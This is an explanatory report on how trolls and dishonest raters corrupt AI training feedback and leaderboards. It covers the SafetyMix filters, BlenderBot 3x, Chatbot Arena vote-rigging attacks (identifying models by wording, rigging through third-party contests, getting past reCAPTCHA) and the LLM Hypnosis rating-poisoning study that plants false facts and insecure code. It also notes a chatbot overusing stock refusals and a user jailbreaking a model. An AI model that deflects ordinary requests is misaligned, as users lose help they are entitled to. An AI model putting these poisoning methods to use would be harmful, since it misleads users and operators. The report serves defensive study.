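The filters need a way to guess which labels are false when nobody has checked them, so Ju and colleagues used cross-validation. Their code divides the training data into three parts, trains a classifier on two of them, and uses it to predict the labels in the third. It repeats this until every message has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it. A label that differs from the prediction is suspicious.

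Per-example removal deletes every suspicious label. Per-user removal deletes all of a user's data if the share of their labels that are suspicious exceeds a threshold. The combined filter first removes users above the threshold, then deletes the remaining users' suspicious labels.

Suppose a user labels ten messages and reverses eight of the labels. The classifier trained on the other data predicts the correct label for eight of the ten messages. One of its two errors matches a false label, so that label doesn't look suspicious, and the other conflicts with one of the user's two honest labels. Seven false labels and one honest one therefore look suspicious, or 80% of the total. With a threshold of 50%, the combined filter deletes all ten.

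Now suppose he had reversed only three labels, including the one that the classifier also gets wrong. Two false labels and one honest one would look suspicious. At 30%, he would pass the first step, and the second would delete those three labels. The filter would keep six honest labels and one false one. The table compares the filters on the same ten messages:

| | Reverses eight labels | Reverses three labels | Honest user |
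|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious labels | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Per-example removal keeps | 1 true, 1 false | 6 true, 1 false | 8 true |
| Per-user removal keeps | Nothing | 7 true, 3 false | 10 true |
| Combined filter keeps | Nothing | 6 true, 1 false | 8 true |

Per-example removal keeps a habitual liar's false labels when they happen to match the prediction. Per-user removal catches the habitual liar but misses an occasional one. The combined filter catches both, but it also removes two correct labels from the honest user.

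Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each label a score:

score = α × *f* + (1 − α) × *g*

Here *f* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. The method removes labels whose score is below a cut-off. With α = 0.5 and a cut-off of 0.5, a label to which the classifier gives a probability of only 0.3 stays if the user's other labels average 0.9 (a score of 0.6) but is removed if they average 0.2 (a score of 0.25). A trusted user can therefore teach the system something its classifier would have got wrong.

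### From 31% errors to 12%

The last column of the next table gives the result of removing exactly the trolls' bad data.

| Users in the training data | No filter | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Combined filter | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| With ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| With master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
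| With lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| With safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| With unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| With gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter reduced the error rate from 31% to 12%. Perfect removal would have reduced it to 8%. When there were no trolls, the filter raised the error rate by one percentage point.

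Ju and colleagues conclude that filters which consider the whole user work best. This holds for the combined filter, and for the soft score against several types of troll. But against ordinary, master and lazy trolls, removing whole users alone worked less well than removing individual examples. A user's record was most valuable when the filter also examined individual labels.

The combined filter caught 83% of the ordinary trolls' bad examples, but nearly half of everything it deleted was good data. That loss hardly matters if honest labels are plentiful, but it could be serious if the deleted labels came mostly from people whose language the classifier handled badly, a possibility SafetyMix did not test.

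Two other methods changed labels instead of removing them. Reversing every suspicious label gave an error rate of 23% with ordinary trolls. Soft bootstrapping, which trains the classifier on a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own prediction, gave 24%.

### Disguised abuse marked as safe

A gaslight troll submits only abuse that is hard to recognise and labels all of it safe. Without a filter, such trolls raised the error rate to 21%. Every removal filter raised it further, to between 28% for the combined filter and 38% for per-user removal. Reversing suspicious labels raised it to 29%, while soft bootstrapping left it at 21%.

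The filters assume that a classifier trained on the rest of the data will usually contradict a false label. Gaslight trolls undermine that assumption because they all label disguised abuse "safe". The helpers submit only ordinary messages, so the data contains no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse. A classifier trained on some gaslight trolls' messages will therefore predict "safe" for the others' disguised abuse, and their labels will appear correct.

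When wrong labels on unsafe messages outnumber correct ones, the helpers' labels can look suspicious. Only a tenth of the messages in the collection Ju and colleagues drew from were unsafe. If the helpers' half of the data had the same proportion, it contained about ten correctly labeled unsafe messages, compared with about a hundred disguised abusive messages marked safe. Per-example removal caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' examples, and 71% of the examples it removed came from helpers.

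But this can't be the whole explanation. Per-user removal deleted only gaslight trolls' examples and caught 63% of them, yet it produced the highest error rate. Ju and colleagues suggest that the lopsided labels and the lack of correctly labelled hard messages contributed, but they do not explain why removing so many bad examples made the classifier worse.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a case from existing chat logs in which a real user tricked a model into ignoring its safety rules, then praised its replies. One case doesn't show how common such users are, but a model trained on that praise would learn that the harmful replies were good.

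Ju and colleagues also tested filters on 527 real messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Users had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers treated every message as if its sender had marked it safe, as in the gaslight experiment. This time the soft score, which considered the user's other messages, identified bad messages better than a filter that looked at each message alone. Unlike in the gaslight experiment, both filters used a safety classifier that earlier researchers had trained on independently labelled data, so the trolls had no chance to teach it their own standard first.

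That test measured only whether the filters could find bad messages, and the researchers did not retrain a chatbot on what was left. They asked crowdworkers whether each message was "a good response", so a dull or confused user could count as a troll.

### Training BlenderBot 3x

In June 2023 Meta published BlenderBot 3x, a version trained on people's conversations with BlenderBot 3. Users had given a thumbs-up to only about 2% of the bot's messages and a thumbs-down to another 2%. So Xu and colleagues trained a reward model, a program that predicts whether people would rate a reply as good or bad, and used it to label the rest.

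They compared several sources of training data. The accuracy figures come from replies on which three crowdworkers had all agreed:

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' clicks | 80.7% |
| Users' clicks after per-user filtering | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings and filtered clicks | 89.2% |

Filtering out suspicious users improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, far less than the gains in SafetyMix. One likely reason is that most real users clicked honestly, while half the SafetyMix data came from trolls. The researchers also used per-user removal here, which had been the weaker method in the simulation.

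Paid ratings were much more valuable than clicks. In a further comparison, 1,931 paid ratings gave an accuracy of 82.5%, slightly better than roughly 79,000 clicks did. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because other crowdworkers' opinions decided which predictions counted as correct. Even so, a few thousand independent ratings may be a cheaper way to deal with unreliable feedback than an elaborate filter.

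Xu and colleagues then trained the chatbot to imitate good replies and avoid bad ones. For bad replies they used a method called Cringe loss. For each word or word fragment in the reply, it selects another that the chatbot considers likely and makes that one more probable relative to the bad one. For example, if a user mentions having a cold and the bot answers "You deserve it", the alternative to "deserve" might be "need", as in "You need some rest". Training would then make "need" more likely in that position and "deserve" less likely.

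Before training the full chatbot, the researchers tried different approaches on a version with 3 billion parameters and scored the results with the reward model:

| Training method | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% |
| Imitating all the users' messages | 79.0% |
| Learning directly from users' clicks | 85.1% |
| Using a reward model trained on users' clicks | 89.5% |
| Using a reward model trained on clicks, paid ratings and safety data | 90.4% |

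Imitating users made the chatbot worse, although a similar method had helped in LIGHT. BlenderBot 3's users were often rude, and people also talk to a chatbot differently from how they want it to talk to them. The scores in the last row are somewhat circular, because the same reward model selected the training examples and scored the result.

For the full model, Xu and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to label the replies. They repeated the training three times, generating and labelling new replies each time. As a precaution, they also discarded approved replies from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages. The reward model did not detect repeated phrases or missing punctuation, so they added simple rules to catch these.

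Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies as good, and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the successive rounds. On the live website, the share of messages with a thumbs-up rose from 2.12% to 3.47%, while thumbs-downs fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. So the chatbot improved by learning from a public that included many trolls. The troll filters' contribution is much less clear, because the researchers did not train a full version without them. The crowdworkers also judged replies to 213 conversations that the researchers had selected as safe, so the 94.4% doesn't measure how the new model responded to people trying to provoke it.

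### Using adversarial conversations as safety data

A troll's message can be useful because it shows what people say when they try to make the chatbot misbehave, which is difficult for a developer to invent. But someone else has to decide whether the chatbot's reply was acceptable, because the troll's opinion of it is not useful.

Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers label messages from the deployment, then added these to the safety classifier's training data. On deployment conversations, the classifier's F1 score for detecting unsafe messages rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. (F1 is high only if a classifier finds most unsafe messages and flags few safe ones.) The old classifier was at a disadvantage in this test because it had been running on the website, so it had already missed any unsafe reply that users saw.

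Performance was unaffected on three of the four older public tests, but on the fourth, which used messages crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier, the score fell from 86 to 79. The researchers nevertheless say that performance on the older tests was unaffected. The crowdworkers' messages come from the same research project as SafetyMix's disguised abuse. Learning from real trolls apparently made the classifier better at detecting the abuse they used, but somewhat worse at detecting the kind that had got past the filters.

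The researchers also used adversarial conversations to teach the small chatbot when to change the subject. Training on good and bad replies had not made it safer. In the most hostile conversations, 60% of its replies were safe after that training, compared with 64% for the original model. The researchers then took conversations that had led to unsafe replies and replaced each unsafe reply with a polite suggestion to talk about something else.

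The chatbot became almost perfectly safe with a single stock reply, but it used the reply so often that the share of its responses scored as good fell to 40%. Microsoft's Zo had similarly avoided offence by refusing to discuss ordinary parts of people's lives. Xu and colleagues corrected the overuse by varying the wording and adding safe conversations in which the stock reply was an example of what not to say. Over 99% of replies in the most hostile conversations were then safe, and the share of good replies returned to 90%. The true safety rate may be lower, because the updated safety classifier both selected many of the training examples and scored the results.

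Xu and colleagues released more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from users who had agreed to share them. Other researchers can use the full set or a version that excludes users who triggered the safety classifier. The filtered version is convenient for teaching a chatbot to converse, but it lacks the examples most useful for teaching it to handle abuse.

### Do the results apply to newer models?

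Nobody seems to have repeated SafetyMix with a modern language model. A larger model might recognise disguised abuse from its earlier training, however many trolls marked it safe, which would make gaslight trolls easier to catch. But real trolls might be harder to catch than the simulated ones in SafetyMix, which followed a fixed rule, accounted for half the data and never adjusted to the filter. Ju and colleagues also left open what happens over several rounds of training, when errors from one round could grow or be corrected in the next.

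*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Meta project at a larger scale. The researchers trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on heart reactions to Meta's chatbot. The model learned to give low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot declines a request. Removing such feedback with a small safety classifier helped only marginally. The researchers kept the adversarial examples and added a separate safety reward, trained on experts' judgements, to counteract them.

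The problem there came mostly from ordinary users who disliked being refused, so it doesn't show how well the filter would have caught trolls. But it supports the same remedy as BlenderBot 3x, getting safety judgements from people other than the users. The separate reward limited the damage, but safety still declined somewhat when the chatbot trained for hearts. Friendly feedback caused trouble too. Users often sent a heart at the end of a chat, so the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye for no reason.

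Other researchers have developed the idea of judging each contributor separately. A user who reverses 80% of his labels is quite informative if the system reverses them back. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that can do this by giving a contributor negative trust. According to the paper, the method may learn the opposite of what its operators want if hostile contributors outnumber honest ones. It may also treat people with unusual but sincere values as liars and reverse their votes.

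Even simply removing feedback can change what a model learns about contested questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent raters from existing feedback data and found that, for 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful. They regard much of the removed feedback as noise, and they may be right, but an operator who sets the threshold for such a filter also decides what the model will learn to call harmful on those prompts.

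Researchers have studied random errors more than deliberate ones. Some language models learn from a fixed collection of people's choices between replies, and an attacker can try to steer such a model by reversing some of those choices. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) still describes a gap in defences against this attack, and proposes training methods that limit the effect of a given number of reversed choices.

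## Chatbot Arena: anonymous votes that rank and train models

Unlike BlenderBot 3's users, visitors to Chatbot Arena vote without knowing which chatbots they are rating. The research group LMSYS opened the public website in April 2023. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two language models, shown as "Model A" and "Model B". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, calling it a tie or rejecting both answers. The site then reveals the models' names and counts the vote towards a public ranking.

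The site has changed its name twice. It moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), became a company in 2025, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* reports that it had collected 82 million votes by June 2026. In October investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). AI companies publicize their rankings, so a company or its fans have a reason to cheat.

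### From votes to scores

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how the site turns votes into a ranking. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a score ξ. The probability that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. If A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, the best estimate of ξ_A − ξ_B is ln(75/25), or about 1.10. The site publishes scores on a scale like the one used in chess, and on that scale A leads B by 191 points.

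The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that voters have never compared. If B beats a third model, C, by the same margin, A's lead over C is 2.20, so A should win 90% of their contests. This lets the site rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair thousands of times. It also means a vote on any pair can slightly change the score of every other model.

### How votes reach the models

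Visitors must agree that their data may be made public, and Chiang and colleagues promised to release more than 100,000 votes. Arena later published another 140,000 conversations. Anyone can train a model on these collections. Zhao, Rush and Goyal say in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) that such open platforms have already helped researchers train reward models.

Companies also learn from the site before they release a model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, says that when the site tests an unreleased model, it gives the developer the model's results and shares conversation data "to help them improve their models". The site's FAQ told visitors that their feedback could "directly influence which models move forward" (LMArena).

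The policy doesn't specify whether developers train on the votes themselves. But votes already shape a company's product if it tests several versions and releases the one voters prefer. False votes could therefore affect people who have never looked at the ranking. The size of this effect is unknown because the studies of vote manipulation measured changes in the ranking and did not train models on the altered votes.

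### Hidden names and random partners

Hiding the models' names works much like random pairing in the ESP Game, which kept colluders from arranging to play together. A fan of one company cannot ask Arena for a contest with that company's model. If he also can't tell which model wrote which answer, he can only judge the answers honestly or guess, and his guesses will not favour any model.

Both protections fail when an answer reveals its source. Players of Google's version of the ESP Game recognised a colluder by words such as "bequeathing". Language models also have habits of wording, and an Arena voter can ask a question that brings them out. A false label in the ESP Game required two players to agree, but each Arena vote counts separately, so one person who recognises a model can vote for it every time it appears.

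Voters can often identify a model by asking its name, but the site discards conversations in which a model's or company's name appears. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, instead trained simple classifiers to recognise 22 models by the words they used. With well-chosen questions, the classifiers identified most of the models with over 95% accuracy.

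In those tests, half the answers came from the model the classifier was looking for. If a site picks two of 129 models at random, a given model appears in only 1.6% of contests. A classifier that also wrongly flagged 5% of the other contests would raise more than three false alarms for each correct identification. The attacker would still do fairly well, because his mistaken votes would be spread across many models while his correct votes would all help the same one.

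Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tried the harder task of identifying which of 25 models had written an answer. Their classifier was right about 79% of the time on questions it had not seen in training. It also identified the model behind 328 of the 360 answers they collected from three models through the real site.

### How many votes move a ranking

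Both teams tested their attacks on copies of the ranking, using about 1.7 million past votes, so that they would not corrupt the real one. Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who voted only when he thought he had recognised his target:

| Change in the simulated ranking | Votes | Contests the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
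| From 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| From 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The last column better measures the attacker's work, since he has to keep asking questions until his target appears. The effort varies a lot. Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their own results include exceptions, such as the move from third to fourth.

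Min and colleagues showed that an attacker can raise a model's rank without waiting for it to appear in a contest. Suppose models A and B have each faced model C 100 times but have never faced each other. A won 60 times and B won 61, so B ranks higher. Two false votes for C against B lower B's win rate to 61 in 102, or 59.8%, which puts A ahead.

In their simulation, an attacker who knew all the models' names and used every contest in this way raised his target by about ten places with 20,000 votes. An attacker who voted only in contests that included the target raised it by about four. With the first method, the target rose five or six places even if it never appeared. The targets started at about 92nd place on average, so the results are weaker evidence about the top of the ranking. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to recognise the models from their answers,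 the average gain was three to five places.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that, in a ranking based on about 100,000 votes, fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes could raise many models by two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's main text ranking has over 5 million votes, so a similar change there might take up to 100,000 manipulated votes. Some of its specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, are close to the size tested.

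Fleisig and colleagues also simulated voters who judged every answer honestly but asked only the kinds of question that suited their favourite model. Adding contests in Hungarian, for example, raised one model from 33rd to 18th place. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because the voter doesn't need to know which model is which. The operator could give each language or topic a fixed weight, but a group of voters could then choose a narrower subject that the operator had not weighted separately.

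### Careless votes and honest disagreement

Voters can also distort the ranking without meaning to. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of 55,000 published votes with random ones and tracked three models: one rose five places, one fell five, and one stayed where it was. When the replacement votes instead favored the model being promoted, each of the three rose at least four places. All three had appeared in relatively few contests, which probably made them easier to move.

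The 10% is an assumption, since nobody knows how many of Arena's voters are careless. Chiang and colleagues asked two experts to judge a sample of contests between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. Visitors agreed with an expert 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. This suggests that most visitors were paying attention, although more evenly matched models would presumably produce more disagreement.

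Disagreement also makes careless voters hard to find. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions with no time limit, and the students often agreed little more than by chance. A filter that deleted every unpopular vote would therefore delete many honest ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each user ranks the models overall, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better.

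Known-answer tests are also hard to use here because many questions have no correct vote. The site could occasionally pair a good answer with gibberish, but that would catch only people who weren't reading, and a saboteur would pass easily.

### Logins, limits and bot checks

Huang and colleagues reported the problem to Arena in August 2024, and Min and colleagues reported it in September. The site's developers worked with Huang's team on defences and said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no such case between late April and late October 2026 either, but it mainly records new models and changes of method. Neither is strong evidence that nobody has tried, since a careful attacker's votes would look much like everybody else's.

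Huang and colleagues measured defences by how much they would cost an attacker. On a site with no defences, the main expense would be building the classifier, at about $440. Arena has always had some protection, so $440 is a lower limit. A cap on votes or questions per account forces the attacker to use more accounts. If each account could start only 100 contests, the 206,000 needed to move a model from fifth to first would require 2,060 accounts. Requiring logins makes those accounts more expensive, especially if each one needs a phone number.

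This is a calculation, and no one has published a measurement of how logins or vote limits have affected cheating on the real site. Arena has limited how many votes each internet address can cast in a day, but attackers can change addresses. Its developers were adding logins in January 2025. In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues were still suggesting that voters might need to log in and verify who they are.

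The site could also ignore votes on repeated questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would then have to train a new classifier for each question, at about $2.20 each, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 contests. But Min and colleagues' classifier worked fairly well on new questions without retraining, so the attack could cost far less.

Bot checks are the only defence that researchers tested by voting on the live site. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 questions and vote "tie" each time, to avoid favouring any model. The program got past Google's reCAPTCHA and the checks run by Cloudflare, a web security company. A hundred votes is too few to show that thousands would get through. The test also showed that an attack would be easiest while a model is new to Arena, because the site shows new models more often. A fifth of the answers came from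 two models that their developer released two days later.

### Looking for unusual voters

Arena also compares each user's votes with other people's votes on the same models. Chiang and colleagues tested this filter on 25 people who had typed repetitive or meaningless questions, such as "hi" 100 times, and 25 ordinary users. At one setting, it flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. It missed the other 12 in the first group, although their behaviour was plainly odd and they were probably not trying to hide it.

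Huang and colleagues found that a similar filter could catch an attacker who always voted for his target and otherwise voted at random. It failed when he followed the public ranking in all other contests. They proposed publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone who voted according to them would reveal himself. Larger errors made it possible to catch more attackers but also made the published ranking less useful to everyone else.

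Min and colleagues had similar results. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, in which the attacker abstained whenever his target was absent. An attacker could avoid this check by varying his votes. A filter based on normal voting behaviour at first detected a more capable attacker, but mostly missed him once he mixed in some ordinary votes.

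Another tested defense filtered individual votes, discarding any vote against a model expected to win more than 70% of the time. The attacker still gained six or seven places. Such a filter would also discard honest votes for an underrated model over a favorite, which the underrated model needs to rise in the ranking.

### Companies that tune models for the voters

The best-known dispute about the ranking was over a special version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted in April 2025, and it involved no false votes. The model reached second place, and many people assumed it was the version Meta had released. But according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize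 for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, said it would add the public version, and tightened its rules.

Under the 2026 policy, a company that wants an early public score must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. Companies may still test several unreleased versions anonymously. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that such testing gave some developers an unfair advantage. A company could test ten equally good versions and release the one that got the luckiest votes. To guard against this, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes.

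Companies could also raise a model's ranking by adding copies of a carefully chosen rival. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, this moved some models up by as many as 15 places. Giving more weight to wins by strong models reduced the largest gain to eight places but slightly increased the average gain.

Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into anonymous contests partway through. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The second bias may arise because a familiar style fits the conversation better, even if the voter doesn't recognise the model. Arena now corrects for both biases statistically.

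In June 2026 Chatbot Arena added a ranking for AI agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks. The ranking uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again. A saboteur could presumably fake these too, by downloading everything his favourite agent produces.

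## Language models trained on users' thumbs up and thumbs down

Several AI companies say they may train on ratings from users of their own products, though it is unclear how far votes on Chatbot Arena feed into training. A user who can only write requests and rate the replies can still influence a model. In laboratory experiments, a few hundred dishonest ratings made a small model favour false statements on multiple-choice tests. In the best-documented failure of a real product, however, the users were probably rating sincerely.

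### Who trains on users' reactions, and how often

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT learns from people's conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI excludes business customers by default. The only screening described there is to reduce personal information. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* mentions filters against hate speech, adult content and spam, but for text from the public web, not for ratings. OpenAI may well check for dishonest raters without saying so, since publishing the rules would help people evade them.

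Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trains on consumers' chats if they allow it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, it may also train on thumbs ratings, which it stores with the conversation for up to five years. Before using a rating, it removes the link to the user's ID, and it does not combine the rating with the same person's other conversations. This protects privacy, but a per-user filter must identify which ratings came from the same person. The filter would have to run before Anthropic removes the link or use a substitute for the ID, and the company doesn't say whether it uses either approach.

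Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on heart reactions and checked its predictions against ten past updates of the chatbot. The model predicted what users would like very well, with a reported correlation of 0.95 between the predicted and actual rates of hearts. The researchers still advise against using it without separate checks on facts and safety, because on its own it would mostly favour a positive tone.

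Large chatbots have usually changed in batches. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The coding tool Cursor updated its Tab feature much faster. Tab suggests the next change while a programmer is typing, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training.

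Nobody had to click a rating button, since accepting a suggestion counted as approval. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

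In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor first tested each version to make sure it had not become noticeably worse. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%.

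Neither account of Cursor's training describes screening for dishonest users. A saboteur could have seen the effect of his choices within hours and tried again the same day. But each round of Composer's training used billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users, so one person's choices would normally have had very little influence. They might have mattered more for a programming library that hardly anybody else used.

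### Learning from the user's next message

Researchers have also tried to do without buttons. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on what users write after reading its reply. Their method gives the model the original request again, this time together with the user's next message, and compares how likely each word of the old reply is with and without that message:

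signal for a word = ln [P(word, given the next message) / P(word, without it)]

Suppose a user complains that an email is too casual. The model gave the word "Hey" a probability of 60% without the complaint and 15% with it, so the signal is ln(0.15/0.60), or about −1.4, and training makes "Hey" less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal and training hardly changes the model.

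The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, selected because they contained some kind of user feedback. The win rate of one model with 8 billion parameters on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly chosen conversations it reached 50.7%, and the model's score on difficult maths and coding questions fell slightly.

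The method adapts much faster to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a model's answers suited that user better than its original version's more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new one. A saboteur with a separate copy could presumably train it just as fast. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and they did not test it against an attack.

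*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tested another method over two rounds, using the updated model's own conversations as data for the second. The model improved in both rounds, but the new feedback came from a simulated user, so the result doesn't show how the method would work with feedback from pranksters.

### How a rating can teach a false fact

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026), a study led from MIT, examines an attacker who can only send requests and rate the model's replies. The attacker can phrase a request so that the model is about equally likely to reply with a true statement or a false one. He then gives a thumbs-up to the false reply and a thumbs-down to the true one.

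One of the false facts is that an invented animal called a wag lives in the jungles of Africa. If the company trains on the attacker's ratings, the model becomes more likely to say this in reply to his requests. Because those requests mention wags, the model may also become more likely to say it when someone else simply asks about wags. If all users share the same model, the change would then affect all of them.

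For most experiments, the researchers used a training method called KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each reply. It first measures how much more likely a reply *y* to a request *x* has become since training began:

*r* = ln [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

Here π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the original model. Training then tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

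loss = 1 − σ(*f* × β × (*r* − *z*))

The rating *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the model reacts, and *z* measures how far the model has moved overall from the original model. The loss falls when a reply with a thumbs-up becomes more likely or a reply with a thumbs-down becomes less likely. The formula does not take into account whether the reply is true or who rated it.

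The attacker wants the model to give the false reply about half the time. If the model already gives it 99% of the time, the reply's probability can rise by only about 1%, so a thumbs-up changes the model very little. If the chance is one in a million, the attacker will probably never see the reply and so can't reward it. At 50%, he sees the reply often enough to reward it, and its probability can still double.

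Getting the models to write the false replies was easy. The open models Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B did so in 47% and 68% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 43%. The researchers did not train GPT-5 on the ratings, so its result shows only that a stronger model will also write replies an attacker could reward.

### What 200 poisoned examples changed

The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from an existing collection of rated replies, which stood in for ordinary users' feedback. The main results are for Zephyr-7B, and the researchers checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B.

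They first gave the attacker a power that no ordinary user has, by putting false replies to plain questions directly into the training data. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. This is an upper limit on what the training can implant, and the results for an attacker with only requests and ratings were much weaker:

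| False content | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 5% | 51% or 65% | Little effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Little effect |
| Insecure code | Not given here | 53% | 60% |

For the invented animals, the higher figure comes from requests that also included the question whose answer the attacker wanted to influence. The insecure code left out a check that the program is connected to the intended website.

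The multiple-choice questions about the animals had two options, so guessing would pick the false one half the time. A result of 51% shows that the model no longer rejected the invented animal, but not that it preferred the false claim. The 65% for animals and 80.7% for news are stronger evidence of a preference, though the model chose the false news a third of the time even before the attack.

The attack on facts and news largely failed on open questions, which are most of what people ask chatbots. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its old answers. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of answers, but one person could hardly supply half of all the ratings on a popular chatbot.

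The insecure code is more worrying because 200 poisoned examples were enough to affect open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write both secure and insecure code, so training only had to make it favor one, whereas it had to learn what a wag was. A programmer may also miss the flaw, because the program still works.

Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed in these experiments, so an operator who checked only general ability before releasing the new model would have noticed nothing.

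The researchers repeated the invented-animals attack with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. They describe the effect as comparable, but the figures are only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. A product's vulnerability may therefore depend a good deal on how the company trains it.

### From a small model to a deployed product

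Hillel and colleagues assembled the poisoned ratings themselves and trained on all of them. A company might limit how many ratings it accepts from one account, discard repeated requests, or combine ratings with other signals before training. A company that checked its ratings could easily find two hundred similar requests about an animal that nobody else has mentioned.

Commercial models are also much larger than the two in the study, and they go through other stages of training, which could weaken a false fact planted by an attacker. A large product brings in far more honest ratings, but it also lets an attacker spread his own over many accounts and weeks.

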